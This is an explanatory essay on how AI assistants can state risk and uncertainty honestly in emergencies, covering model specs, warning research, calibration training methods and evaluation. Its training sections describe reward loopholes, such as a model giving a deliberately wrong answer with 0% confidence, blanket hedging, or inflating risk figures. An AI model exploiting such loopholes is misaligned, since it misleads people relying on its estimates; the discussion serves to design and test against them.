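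OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version treats truthfulness about the model's uncertainty as part of honesty and drops most of the detailed guidance on style. Developers who want to rely on the 2025 rules about percentages and round numbers should check them against the current text. The Model Spec is generally moving toward judgment, since OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to handle situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

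The 2025 version promises ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information when there is a danger to life. The blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists another rule from that year, "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm". Both support telling the user to call an ambulance first, but neither settles whether the reply should contain a percentage.

These documents describe OpenAI's aims. OpenAI published tests in March 2026 in which its models complied with the Spec 72% to 89% of the time, with GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. Those rates cover the whole Spec, so they don't show how often a model handles uncertainty properly. OpenAI has also released newer models since then.

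Anthropic has published a comparable document for its Claude models, called a constitution. *Anthropic Updates Claude's Constitution With New Detail on Safety, Ethics, and Helpfulness* reports that Claude should direct people to emergency services or give basic safety guidance when there is a risk to human life. Under the constitution published in January 2026, Claude should also convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Applied to risk figures, this rules out both making up a "17.3%" and withholding a useful rate that Claude has available.

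Weather services had to decide whether to include uncertainty in urgent warnings long before AI assistants did. The National Research Council, advising the US National Weather Service, called this a dilemma for tornadoes, flash floods and other dangers that leave people minutes to react. Research on risk communication suggested that people act on clear, consistent messages that name the danger and recommend a specific response. Adding uncertainty could make the message less clear and delay lifesaving action.

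But people may still be uncertain when a warning doesn't mention uncertainty. Many have lived through warnings of storms that never came, so they guess how far to believe the next one, and a bad guess can delay action too. The council concluded that warnings should at least include some consistent information about confidence. This was a judgment rather than an experimental result, and the council was writing in 2006 about official forecasters, who have radar and a record of past warnings. An assistant has a weaker claim to be believed, which is a reason to keep its advice simple and to say where the advice comes from.

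### Paternalism, hidden values and crowded hospitals

Some people will object that an assistant shouldn't decide which numbers an adult can handle. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept much of this. The Decoder quotes a line in Anthropic's constitution about treating users as "intelligent adults" who can decide what is good for them. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model can point out consequences the user has overlooked, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide on reflection as the user's actual decision.

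The objection is decisive against refusing a direct request for the number. It is much weaker against putting the number second, since the man loses only the few seconds it takes to read "Call an ambulance now". The decision is harder when someone doesn't ask. A frightened person may not know that a useful figure exists, and if the assistant gives it only on request, people who are used to questioning doctors will get more information than others. A developer could reduce this unfairness by having the assistant offer the figure after the advice, though this adds a sentence to read.

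A second complaint, which is correct, is that the threshold looks like mathematics but contains a value judgment. Nothing in medicine or statistics makes a timely call worth exactly 49 needless ones, and *The threshold model revisited* criticizes the original model for not explicitly taking the decision maker's values into account. The costs also differ greatly between people. If going to hospital means leaving a small child alone or paying a ruinous bill, C might be 3 instead of 1. That raises the threshold from 2% to about 6%, and the bottom of the man's range no longer justifies calling. For a family with a bedridden grandmother, the evacuation itself could be dangerous.

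An assistant would still be making this judgment without the formula. If it tells everyone with a 5% risk to call an ambulance, it is treating one necessary call as worth at least 19 needless ones. Writing the ratio down lets doctors and patients argue about it. The assistant usually knows more than the man about the benefit of early treatment, but he knows more about what he would lose by going, so the sample reply to his refusal asks him about that. Asking before giving the advice would usually be a mistake, because few people would lose enough by going to change the advice.

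Harm to other people is harder to deal with. Suppose 10,000 people with chest pain write to an assistant and 3% of them have acute coronary syndrome, a rate within the range for primary care. If they all go to hospital, 9,700 of the trips are needless. At the illustrative values, the benefit to the other 300 people is 300 × 49 = 14,700 units and the harm from the needless trips is 9,700, for a net gain of 5,000. But those 9,700 people also take up ambulances and beds. If the resulting delays to other patients double the harm from each needless trip, the total harm is 19,400 and the gain becomes a loss of 4,700.

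So the same advice can be right for each person who considers only the consequences for themselves, but wrong for everybody together. Japan's principle of acting when in doubt largely avoids this problem, because an earthquake drill in one town doesn't take an ambulance away from another.

Distinguishing serious cases from harmless ones more accurately would help more than raising the threshold. If the assistant could keep half of the harmless cases at home while missing only three of the 300 real ones, the advice would again produce a net gain, of about 4,900 units, even at the doubled cost. It is doubtful that an assistant can do this for chest pain, given how poorly the Dutch telephone protocol separated the two groups. It looks more achievable in urology, given the results of Cai and colleagues. Many patients also have options between calling an ambulance and doing nothing, such as a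 nurse's telephone line or a same-day appointment, and each option has its own threshold.

If an assistant treats every rain shower as a possible flood, people will learn to discount its later warnings, as the National Research Council describes for official ones. In Fadurudeen's test, the version of the model with live alerts and an instruction not to invent urgency avoided such needless alarms. An assistant can therefore give urgent advice when it is warranted without constant alarm, but developers need to test it on quiet days as well as dangerous ones.

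## Training assistants to state uncertainty honestly

A developer can instruct an assistant to tell the man "5% to 30%" instead of "17.3%". But in Fadurudeen's weather test, telling the model to admit that it couldn't see live alerts did little to stop false reassurance. The alternative is to train the model differently, and several methods now make stated confidence much better calibrated. However, nearly all of them use questions with known answers, unlike the question of whether the man is having a heart attack, which nobody can answer yet.

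### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam on which a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Developers want high scores on tests scored this way, so their models learn to guess. The researchers asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

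Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that adding a few honesty tests won't help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. They would instead state a penalty in each question. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model with probability p of being right, answering is worth

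p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a 50% target, 3 points for a 75% target (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for a 90% target. The arithmetic is the same as for the action threshold, with answering in place of calling an ambulance.

Such a penalty would teach a model when to answer, but the model would learn which percentage to give only if the reward depended on that percentage.

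### A reward for honest probabilities

Let q be the stated probability, p the true probability and o the outcome (1 or 0). The reward −(q − o)² is the Brier score with a minus sign, so higher is better. The formula used earlier for the cost of rounding gives the average reward:

−p(1 − p) − (p − q)²

The model can change only the second term, which is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise. Stating the true probability therefore earns the most on average. The table shows this for a true risk of 20%.

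| Stated risk | Reward if it happens | Reward if it doesn't | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 10% | −0.81 | −0.01 | −0.17 |
| 20% | −0.64 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 | −0.80 |

The developer needs to know only what happened in each case, not that the risk is 20%. But stating 20% instead of 10% improves the average score by just 0.01, and chance affects the score in a single case far more than that, so the training needs many cases.

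Without squaring the error, the model would learn to call every risk below 50% zero. If the reward were minus the distance between the stated risk q and the outcome o, then for a true risk of 20%, the reward would average −0.20 for stating 0% and −0.32 for stating 20%.

### Scoring the answer and the confidence together

When a model has to give both an answer and its confidence, the Brier reward alone has a loophole. A model can give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a correct answer:

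reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. A calibrated model with probability p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

Replacing the Brier term with the log score, a common alternative, can give a deliberately wrong answer a higher reward than an honest one. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. With it, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would receive about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would receive zero.

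In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes several replies to each question, each with an analysis of its own uncertainty. A program scores the replies, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The researchers trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would have good reason to be unsure.

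RLCR was almost as accurate as ordinary right-or-wrong training, at 62.1% against 63.0%, but its ECE was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other sets of questions, the ECE was 0.21 with RLCR, 0.46 with ordinary training and 0.40 with neither. Ordinary training therefore made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions, while RLCR made it much better, though an average gap of 21 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy is still large.

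The reward improved calibration much more than the written analysis did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.37 to 0.34, which suggests that developers are unlikely to get the same result with a prompt.

### Percentages a model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward percentages that the model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three small open models rated their confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of replies, and that even their wrong answers mostly came with high ratings. The paper also proves that training pushes a model toward or away from a percentage in proportion to how often the model uses it, so a model that almost always writes "95" gets little chance to learn when "30" would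 be better.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, gives the model practice with the whole scale before reinforcement learning begins.

1. The model answers each training question 50 times.
2. Each reply gets a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 replies that were right and its own result, which counts as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 60% were right, the right replies get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, which still averages 60%.
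3. The developer selects equal numbers of replies for each target. Otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%.
4. The model trains on these replies. It learns confidence from all of them, but reasoning only from the right ones, so it doesn't learn to imitate mistakes.

Wang and colleagues tested CalibSFT with five versions of reinforcement learning, on eight sets of math questions and eight sets of other questions. Average calibration and discrimination improved with all five. With one of them, RLCR, on Qwen3-8B, CalibSFT reduced the expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) from 0.145 to 0.086 on math and from 0.312 to 0.182 on the other questions.

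Letting the model state any whole percentage, instead of only multiples of five, reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.121 to 0.086 on math, the kind of question it had trained on, but only from 0.193 to 0.182 on other questions. AUC, which measures how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, changed by less than 0.003 in both cases.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on the probabilities it gives to every possible confidence score, rather than on one sampled percentage. After the model answers a question, the developer reads its token probabilities for all the numbers from 0 to 100. Training minimizes the average Brier score of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "90" a probability of 70% and "20" a probability of 30%, and its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.58, and shifting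 probability toward "20" would reduce it. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. The training signal doesn't depend on which number the model happens to write, but it is still weak for numbers the model almost never uses.

The table gives the ECE before and after training for the three methods.

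| Method | Model | Questions like the training set | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 |
| ConfTuner | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| ConfTuner | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | Qwen3-8B | 0.34 → 0.09 | 0.47 → 0.18 |

The question sets differ, so the rows don't show which method is best. But in three of the four rows, calibration after training was worse on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, and in the fourth it was poor on both. All the models are small, and much larger ones might generalize better.

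A failed experiment shows how much depends on the training examples. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), the small model Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Cacioli used the number of correct answers to each question to set a target confidence from 5% to 95%, then trained the model to state that confidence in a single reply. Cacioli calls the target self-consistency, although it counts correct answers and so requires an answer key.

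Cacioli had published the plan in advance, including a rule to keep only questions where the model's most common answer was right. The plan failed. The AUC of the model's confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, about chance level, and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. The rule had removed nearly all the examples with low confidence, so the model learned to write "95%" regardless of the question.

Putting the other 893 questions back raised the AUC to 0.774, but accuracy remained about 50%. Cacioli tried this only after seeing the first result, so it needs replication. The model also stated almost no confidence figures other than 95% and 5%. Its answers were right 77% of the time when it stated 95% and 22% of the time when it stated 5%. It could therefore sort better answers from worse ones, but it could not express a risk like the man's 17%.

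### Hedging words and the reader's forecast

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) presents Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method that trains models to express uncertainty in words instead of percentages. A model first answers each question ten times. For each answer, a program calculates the percentage of the other answers that don't contradict it and chooses a matching word, such as "unlikely" for 20–30% or "likely" for 55–70%. Another model adds the word to the answer, and the original model trains on the result.

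They measured how well the wording matched the consistency of the model's answers, where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. For the open model OLMo2 13B, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.78. Asking the model to express uncertainty produced a score of only 0.58. Results were similar on two other question sets, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

"Faithful" here means faithful to the model's own answers, which can all be wrong. If the assistant told the man "no heart attack" ten times out of ten, this method would teach it to say it was certain. The wording can also be strange. When asked who directed a film, one trained model answered "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director", which sounds like a denial but was its best guess.

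In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues judge a text by the forecasts its readers make. The model writes a long answer. A second language model acts as the reader, who sees the text and a related question and gives a probability for each possible answer to the question. The writer's reward is the log score of the reader's forecast.

This comes closer to what the man needs. If "unlikely" led readers to estimate a 40% risk when the true risk was 17%, the writer would lose reward, even if the word perfectly matched the agreement among its own answers. The weakness is that the simulated reader isn't frightened and reads to the end. A developer could base the simulated reader on the responses of real people under time pressure, but very few studies of such people exist.

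### Learning from recorded outcomes

Training methods so far mostly teach assistants to state how confident they are that an answer is correct. Trivia answers can be checked against an answer key, but checking a risk estimate for someone in an emergency requires records of what happened to similar people. News forecasting is a good test of such training because each event eventually happens or doesn't.

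*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions whose outcomes were already known. The model saw only news from before a cutoff date. On 965 new questions, training with the Brier reward reduced expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, from 0.110 to 0.057. It also raised the AUC, which measures how well forecasts separate events that happened from those that didn't, from 0.725 to 0.751. Training with the log score gave the lowest ECE, 0.043. The main comparison trained one model for each reward, so the small differences between rewards could be due to chance.

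The log score has another advantage for emergencies, because it penalizes errors about small risks more heavily. Under the Brier score, stating 0.1% when the risk is 1% adds the same penalty on average as stating 50.9% when the risk is 50%. Under the log score, the first error adds almost 90 times as much as the second.

The benefits of training on outcomes extend somewhat beyond the training questions. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that they persisted on 293 independently written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which trained a model to search for evidence before forecasting, found 30–40% lower calibration error in every version of the experiment. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training on about 50,000 news questions also improved calibration on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination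 via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained only on mathematics became better calibrated on obscure facts, even though it got very few of them right. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that resolved questions can appear in a model's earlier training data, so the model may already have read how an old event turned out.

The closest work to emergency medicine is *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026). The researchers took notes from 702 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients, and cut each record at a random point. The model read the notes before the cut and estimated the chance of later events, such as needing a ventilator or dying in hospital. The notes after the cut showed whether those events happened. This produced 6,900 questions,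 500 of them for testing.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 0.127 | 0.199 | 0.699 |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 0.040 | 0.145 | 0.799 |
| GPT-5, no special training | 0.042 | 0.146 | 0.795 |
| 24.8% for every question | – | 0.200 | – |

Before training, the model's Brier score was barely better than if it had given the same percentage every time. After training, it was much better calibrated and better at ranking the cases. But GPT-5 did almost as well without the training, so a leading current model might gain less from it.

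The test patients came from the same hospital as the training patients, so the experiment can't show whether the model would stay calibrated at another hospital, let alone on messages typed at home. It might not, since Lee and colleagues' model was well calibrated on medical exams but greatly overestimated hospital patients' risk of death. Another language model also wrote the experiment's questions and decided the outcomes from the notes, so some outcomes may be wrong.

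*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) notes that correcting the percentages afterwards, as Lee and colleagues did, requires data on local outcomes and may still fail if conditions change. Adding similar past patients to the prompt is simpler, but it made models predict death less often without improving their predictions (*Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, 2026).

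To train an assistant to answer the man's question, a developer would need messages or calls like his, linked to later diagnoses. The Dutch out-of-hours services have such records, though only in the thousands. Data from an assistant's own chats would be biased, because the developer would mostly learn the outcomes of people who went to hospital. Suppose 1,000 people write in, and 300 go to hospital, where 45 turn out to be having heart attacks. Another 14 of the 700 who stay at home also have heart attacks. The true rate is 5.9%, but a model trained only on the hospital cases would estimate 15%.

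For some outcomes, the assistant's advice would also change the data. If it sends everyone with dangerous symptoms to hospital and treatment saves them, the records will show few deaths. A model trained on those records could then rate the symptoms as harmless.

### Taking the number from outside

The model can instead look up the number or pass the facts to a validated calculator. It then only has to read the person's message correctly, which is much easier than estimating a risk. Details the person leaves out can still cause serious errors.

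Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested a system on 1,200 invented emergency cases and six medical scores, including HEART. A language model marks each fact as present, absent or unknown and quotes the supporting words. Ordinary code then calculates every score still possible and prompts the user only for unknown facts that could change the risk category.

HEART gives up to two points for each of five items, and a total of 0–3 is low risk, 4–6 moderate and 7 or more high. Suppose the man's answers give him two points. He has had no heart tracing or blood test, and these could add as many as four more, so his score could be anywhere from 2 to 6. An honest system would report that his risk could be low or moderate, whereas one that treated the missing tests as normal would give him a score of 2 and call him low risk.

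In the experiment, treating missing facts as normal led to under-triage in 8.5% of patients, compared with 0.1% for the system that kept track of unknowns. That system chose the right category in 99.4% of cases and asked about half as many questions as one that requested every missing fact. Claude Opus 5.5, working without this structure, was just as accurate when a simulated doctor answered its questions perfectly. When the doctor made mistakes or couldn't answer, Claude was slightly less accurate than the structured system, at 83.5% against 87.0%.

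The high accuracy depends on someone being able to supply the missing information. Vera Zúñiga also examined 584 real case reports, and only 52% contained enough information to determine the category. For HEART, the figure was 13%. The man at home can't supply the missing test results, but the code is still useful to him because it shows that his score is undetermined. When information is unavailable, Vera Zúñiga recommends assuming the highest category still possible.

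The assistant can also take the number from an official forecast or a published rate. It should then give the source, the event and period the number covers, the group or area it describes, and its range. "10.5% of 10,033 ambulance journeys for chest pain in one Danish region were for heart attacks" lets the man with chest pain see why the figure might not fit him. In a short reply, the assistant can say "about 1 in 10" and link to the details.

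A model can copy a figure wrongly even when it has the right one available. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes checking each number before the user sees it. The system retrieves official figures and gives each one an identifier. The model must attach the matching identifier to any number it takes from them. A separate program compares the number with the original, and the display marks it as verified only if they match.

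The developer decides what counts as a match. A drug dose might have to be identical, while a growth rate of 5.7% could appear as 6% if the rules allow rounding. The rules could also allow "about 1 in 10" for the Danish 10.5%. The assistant's own "17.3%" would appear without the mark because it doesn't come from an official figure. Since the program adds the mark, the model can't fake one by writing "verified".

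The check can't establish that the official figure is true or that the model's reasoning is sound, so the Danish rate would pass even in a reply to a healthy 20-year-old. Solatorio also warns that users may think the mark guarantees the whole answer. In emergencies, a developer might do better to block unverified doses, because a frightened person could easily overlook a missing mark.

### How training can go wrong

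A badly chosen reward can teach a model to refuse to give estimates. A reward of the form −(q − o)² is never above zero, so if abstention earns zero, no forecast can score better than abstaining. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes two penalties for a missing forecast, −1 and −0.25. The second equals the reward for always saying 50%. An honest estimate of 17% earns −0.14 on average, so the model scores better by giving it than by abstaining. The same penalty would push an assistant to invent a percentage for the cracked apartment building, so the developer needs to include cases like that in training and reward abstention in them.

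A similar problem arises when a model chooses its own answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, a model trained with a reward equivalent to Damani and colleagues' answered "Unknown" and stated almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. Under that reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, so the reward did little to encourage guessing. Adding another point for each correct answer reduced the share to about 4%.

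Another danger is that a model may learn to give everyone the same average risk. Suppose half the people who describe chest pain have a 5% risk and half have a 29% risk. Telling everyone 17% earns an average Brier reward of −0.141, while giving each group its own risk earns −0.127. The reward only slightly favors separate figures, so a model may give the average if it has few examples or the groups are hard to tell apart. Rewarding only a low ECE would give the model no incentive to distinguish the groups.

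A model learns blanket hedging from graders who punish confident mistakes but not needless caution. It adds "I can't be certain" to everything, including "Call an ambulance now". Band and colleagues' reward discourages this, because a reader who sees the same hedge everywhere can't make good forecasts. But it doesn't reward good advice. Two replies that lead to the same forecast receive the same reward, even if one begins by telling the reader to call an ambulance and the other leaves that to the last line, so the advice needs a separate reward.

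The most tempting mistake may be to punish underestimates more than overestimates, since missing a heart attack is so much worse than a wasted trip. If the developer multiplies the penalty by w when the event happens, the best figure for the model to state is no longer p but

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 49, the ratio of benefit to cost in the ambulance example, a model that correctly estimates the risk at 17% would do best by stating 91%. That would get the man to hospital, but it would be false, and people would learn to ignore such figures. The harm of a missed heart attack should instead be counted in the threshold for action, so that the assistant recommends an ambulance at a risk of 17% and still reports the risk as 17%.

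## Testing an assistant's emergency estimates

A developer who has trained an assistant to give honest risk estimates still has to check that it gives them when the user is frightened and in a hurry. No single score is enough, because useless rules, such as sending everybody to hospital, do well on some scores.

### Building the cases

The best test cases come from records that show what happened afterwards. For chest pain, these could be calls to an out-of-hours service, linked to the callers' later diagnoses. For floods, a tester can give the assistant old warnings and river levels and compare its replies with the time the water arrived. The events should be too recent to appear in the model's training data.

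When outcomes for individual cases aren't available, a tester can compare the assistant's estimates with well-established frequencies. If a message says only that someone is going to hospital by ambulance with chest pain, the estimate should be close to the published rate for such people.

The cases should include rare dangers, such as a tear in the body's main artery, and harmless conditions that resemble dangerous ones, such as a strained chest muscle. The *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, from the clinical software maker Cortico Health Technologies, uses 640 synthetic patients who need prompt attention and 260 who don't. Including both kinds of case can reveal opposite faults in the same product. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in about half of its replies about two emergencies, and more care than necessary in 65% of its replies about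 non-urgent cases.

Test cases are usually tidier than real messages, because doctors write them and often include examination results that people don't have at home. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, 2024) took 45 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors about their symptoms, and corrected little more than typing errors and units. Five language models chose the right level of care for 67.6% of these posts, compared with 57.8% of 45 standard cases written by clinicians. Llama 2 ranked last on the standard cases but second on the posts, although the models' scores on the posts were very close.

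Real messages are therefore not always harder, but the published percentages imply that only two of the 45 posts were emergencies, so the experiment is weak evidence about emergencies. For the same reason, testers need both ordinary messages and dangerous cases chosen on purpose. Kopka and colleagues recommend collecting new cases for each test, since the published ones and their answers may be in the models' training data.

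Each case then needs eight versions: calm or frightened, with or without a deadline, and with or without a request for a percentage. The man with the tight chest could write, "My chest has felt tight for twenty minutes. Should I be worried?" or "I'm terrified. My chest has felt tight for twenty minutes and my lift leaves in five. What's the percentage chance it's a heart attack?" The frightened version shouldn't add symptoms such as sweating. Anxiety can accompany a heart attack, so a slightly higher estimate is acceptable, but the assistant shouldn't leave out the number or delay its advice because the user is afraid.

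With 400 cases, this produces 3,200 replies, plus those from repeating the prompts in new chats to see how much the figures vary. The extra versions show how wording affects the replies, but they add little evidence about calibration because there are still only 400 outcomes.

### Recording the replies

Before scoring any replies, the tester should record a few facts about each one. The table shows these facts for the reply "There is a 17.3% chance that this is a heart attack. You should call an ambulance."

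| What to record | Result |
|---|---|
| Does a number appear? | Yes |
| What does it refer to? | The chance of a heart attack now |
| How exact is it? | One decimal place |
| What source does the reply give? | None |
| Does the urgent action come first? | No |

The second row matters because a reply may state the assistant's confidence in its advice instead of a risk, and it would be a mistake to score that confidence as a risk.

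The tester also needs to decide in advance how to score a range. If a reply gives a best guess, as in "my rough guess is 15%, but it could be anywhere from 5% to 30%", the 15% is the natural figure to score. If it gives only the range, the tester can use the midpoint.

Testers need to count replies without a number separately, because dropping them would make an assistant that gave figures only in easy cases look better than one that also tried the hard ones. The test should also include cases that have no good estimate, such as the cracked apartment building, so that withholding a number is sometimes the right response.

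### Scoring probabilities in groups

Checking a 20% estimate takes a group of cases, because a single outcome can't show whether it was right. If an assistant tells 200 people there is a 20% chance they are having a heart attack, about 40 of them should be having one, though chance alone could easily produce anything from 29 to 51. A count of 80 would show that the estimates were much too low.

A triage experiment shows that calibration alone is a poor test. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 135 partial case histories and asked for the probability that each of four responses was right: asking for more information, self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. It also scored a forecast that ignored the patient and always gave each response's frequency in other cases.

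| Forecast | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Same figures for every patient | 0.009 | 0.730 |
| Jev, a model built to output probabilities | 0.226 | 0.610 |
| GPT Sol | 0.241 | 0.632 |
| 25% for every response | – | 0.750 |

The Brier scores here add up the errors for all four responses, so they are higher than for a yes-or-no question. The forecast that ignored the patient had by far the best calibration, but its Brier score was barely better than that of a forecast giving each response 25%. It always gave non-urgent care the highest probability, so anyone following it would have missed all 26 urgent cases, 22 of which Jev recognized.

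Even a model that distinguishes higher-risk from lower-risk patients can be well calibrated on average and still fail on the most dangerous cases. Suppose an assistant estimates a 1% risk of a heart attack for each of 10,000 people.

| Symptoms | People | Stated risk | Heart attacks | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of a harmless cause | 9,000 | 1% | 45 | 0.5% |
| Unusual signs of a heart attack | 1,000 | 1% | 55 | 5.5% |
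| Everyone | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 1% |

The calibration error is zero because the overestimates for one group cancel the underestimates for the other. But if the threshold for calling an ambulance is a 2% risk, the assistant has wrongly reassured 1,000 people whose risk is almost three times the threshold.

In practice, a model's overconfidence on some questions can cancel out its underconfidence on others when the errors are averaged. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) examined how confident 12 language models were in their answers on four benchmarks, using a method that learns which questions have similar errors without predefined groups. Many combinations of model and benchmark had some groups of questions with overconfidence and others with underconfidence, though in other combinations the errors were mostly in one direction.

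A tester should still check the obvious groups, such as women, older people and people with diabetes. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) separates two reasons why errors may differ between groups. One group may have more of the cases that the model gets wrong for everybody, or the model may treat similar people from different groups differently. If an assistant underestimates women's risk because it misjudges nausea in both sexes, the developer needs to fix how it handles nausea. If the tester checks enough groups, some will look badly calibrated by chance, so the tester should confirm any problem on new cases.

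Ordinary triage scores can hide dangerous failures in a similar way. When Xiao and colleagues tested models on breathing problems, the under-triage rate over all 150 questions was 4.7% for ChatGPT-5.5 and 13.3% for Grok 4.1. Each overall rate was about three-fifths of that model's rate for emergencies.

Adding extra emergencies to the test also makes accurate estimates look too low. Suppose half the test cases are emergencies, compared with 5% of real messages, and 83 of the 100 cases to which the assistant gave a 20% risk turn out to be emergencies. The method in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by weighting the cases. Each emergency counts as 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 of a case, and each harmless case counts as 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The 83 emergencies then count as 8.3 cases and the 17 harmless cases as 32.3, so the corrected rate is about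 20%, which matches the assistant's estimate.

The correction works only if the test's emergencies and harmless cases each resemble their real counterparts, which unusually deceptive look-alikes do not. The safest approach is to measure calibration on a random sample of messages and report the deliberately difficult cases separately.

### Scoring arrival times

The family by the river may want to know when the water will arrive. The answer is a number of hours, so the tester needs a score for ranges. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the interval score, which adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing:

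interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the range missed

Lower scores are better. α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the range, so a 90% range has α = 0.1, and each hour by which the outcome misses the range adds 20 to the score. The table shows the scores of four 90% ranges for water that arrives after 6 hours.

| Forecast | Width | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
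| 2 to 5 hours | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| 1 to 8 hours | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 5 to 7 hours | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 to 24 hours | 24 | 0 | 24 |

A narrow range scores well only if it is usually right. Moving the upper end an hour later adds 1 penalty point but removes 20 if the water arrives after the new end. Moving it later therefore improves the expected score until the chance of a later arrival falls to about 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so an assistant that knows its own uncertainty does best by honestly reporting the range that leaves 5% of outcomes on each side and 90% inside.

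In a single flood, a lucky guess can score better than a range that reflects the real uncertainty, so the tester should average the scores over many floods. Bracher and colleagues also suggest looking at short-term and long-term forecasts separately, because large errors in long-term forecasts can dominate the average.

The interval score penalizes early and late misses equally. If the assistant says "2 to 5 hours", the score is 23 whether the water arrives after one hour or after six, but at one hour the family may still be packing. The tester should therefore count early arrivals separately.

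A tester can't use this score to evaluate a range of probabilities such as "5% to 30%", because the tester can observe when water arrives but not what the man's risk was.

Language models have often given ranges that are too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models for ranges on estimation questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Ranges that were supposed to contain the answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time. Asking for higher confidence barely helped. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% confidence, and 64% when they asked for 99%.

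The models were small and are now old, but the remedy could work for newer ones. Epstein and colleagues measured how far the ranges missed on questions with known answers, then widened new ranges by the amount that would have covered 99% of those answers. The widened ranges contained the right answer about 99% of the time, and the interval score fell by 54%. A developer could do the same with past floods if future ones resemble them.

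### Checking what readers believe and do

A test that grades only the text of an assistant's replies will miss failures in how people use the assistant. A reply can give a well-calibrated risk of 17%, and the user may still not seek help. Ramaswamy and colleagues point to studies in which people left out symptoms and misapplied advice even when it was correct.

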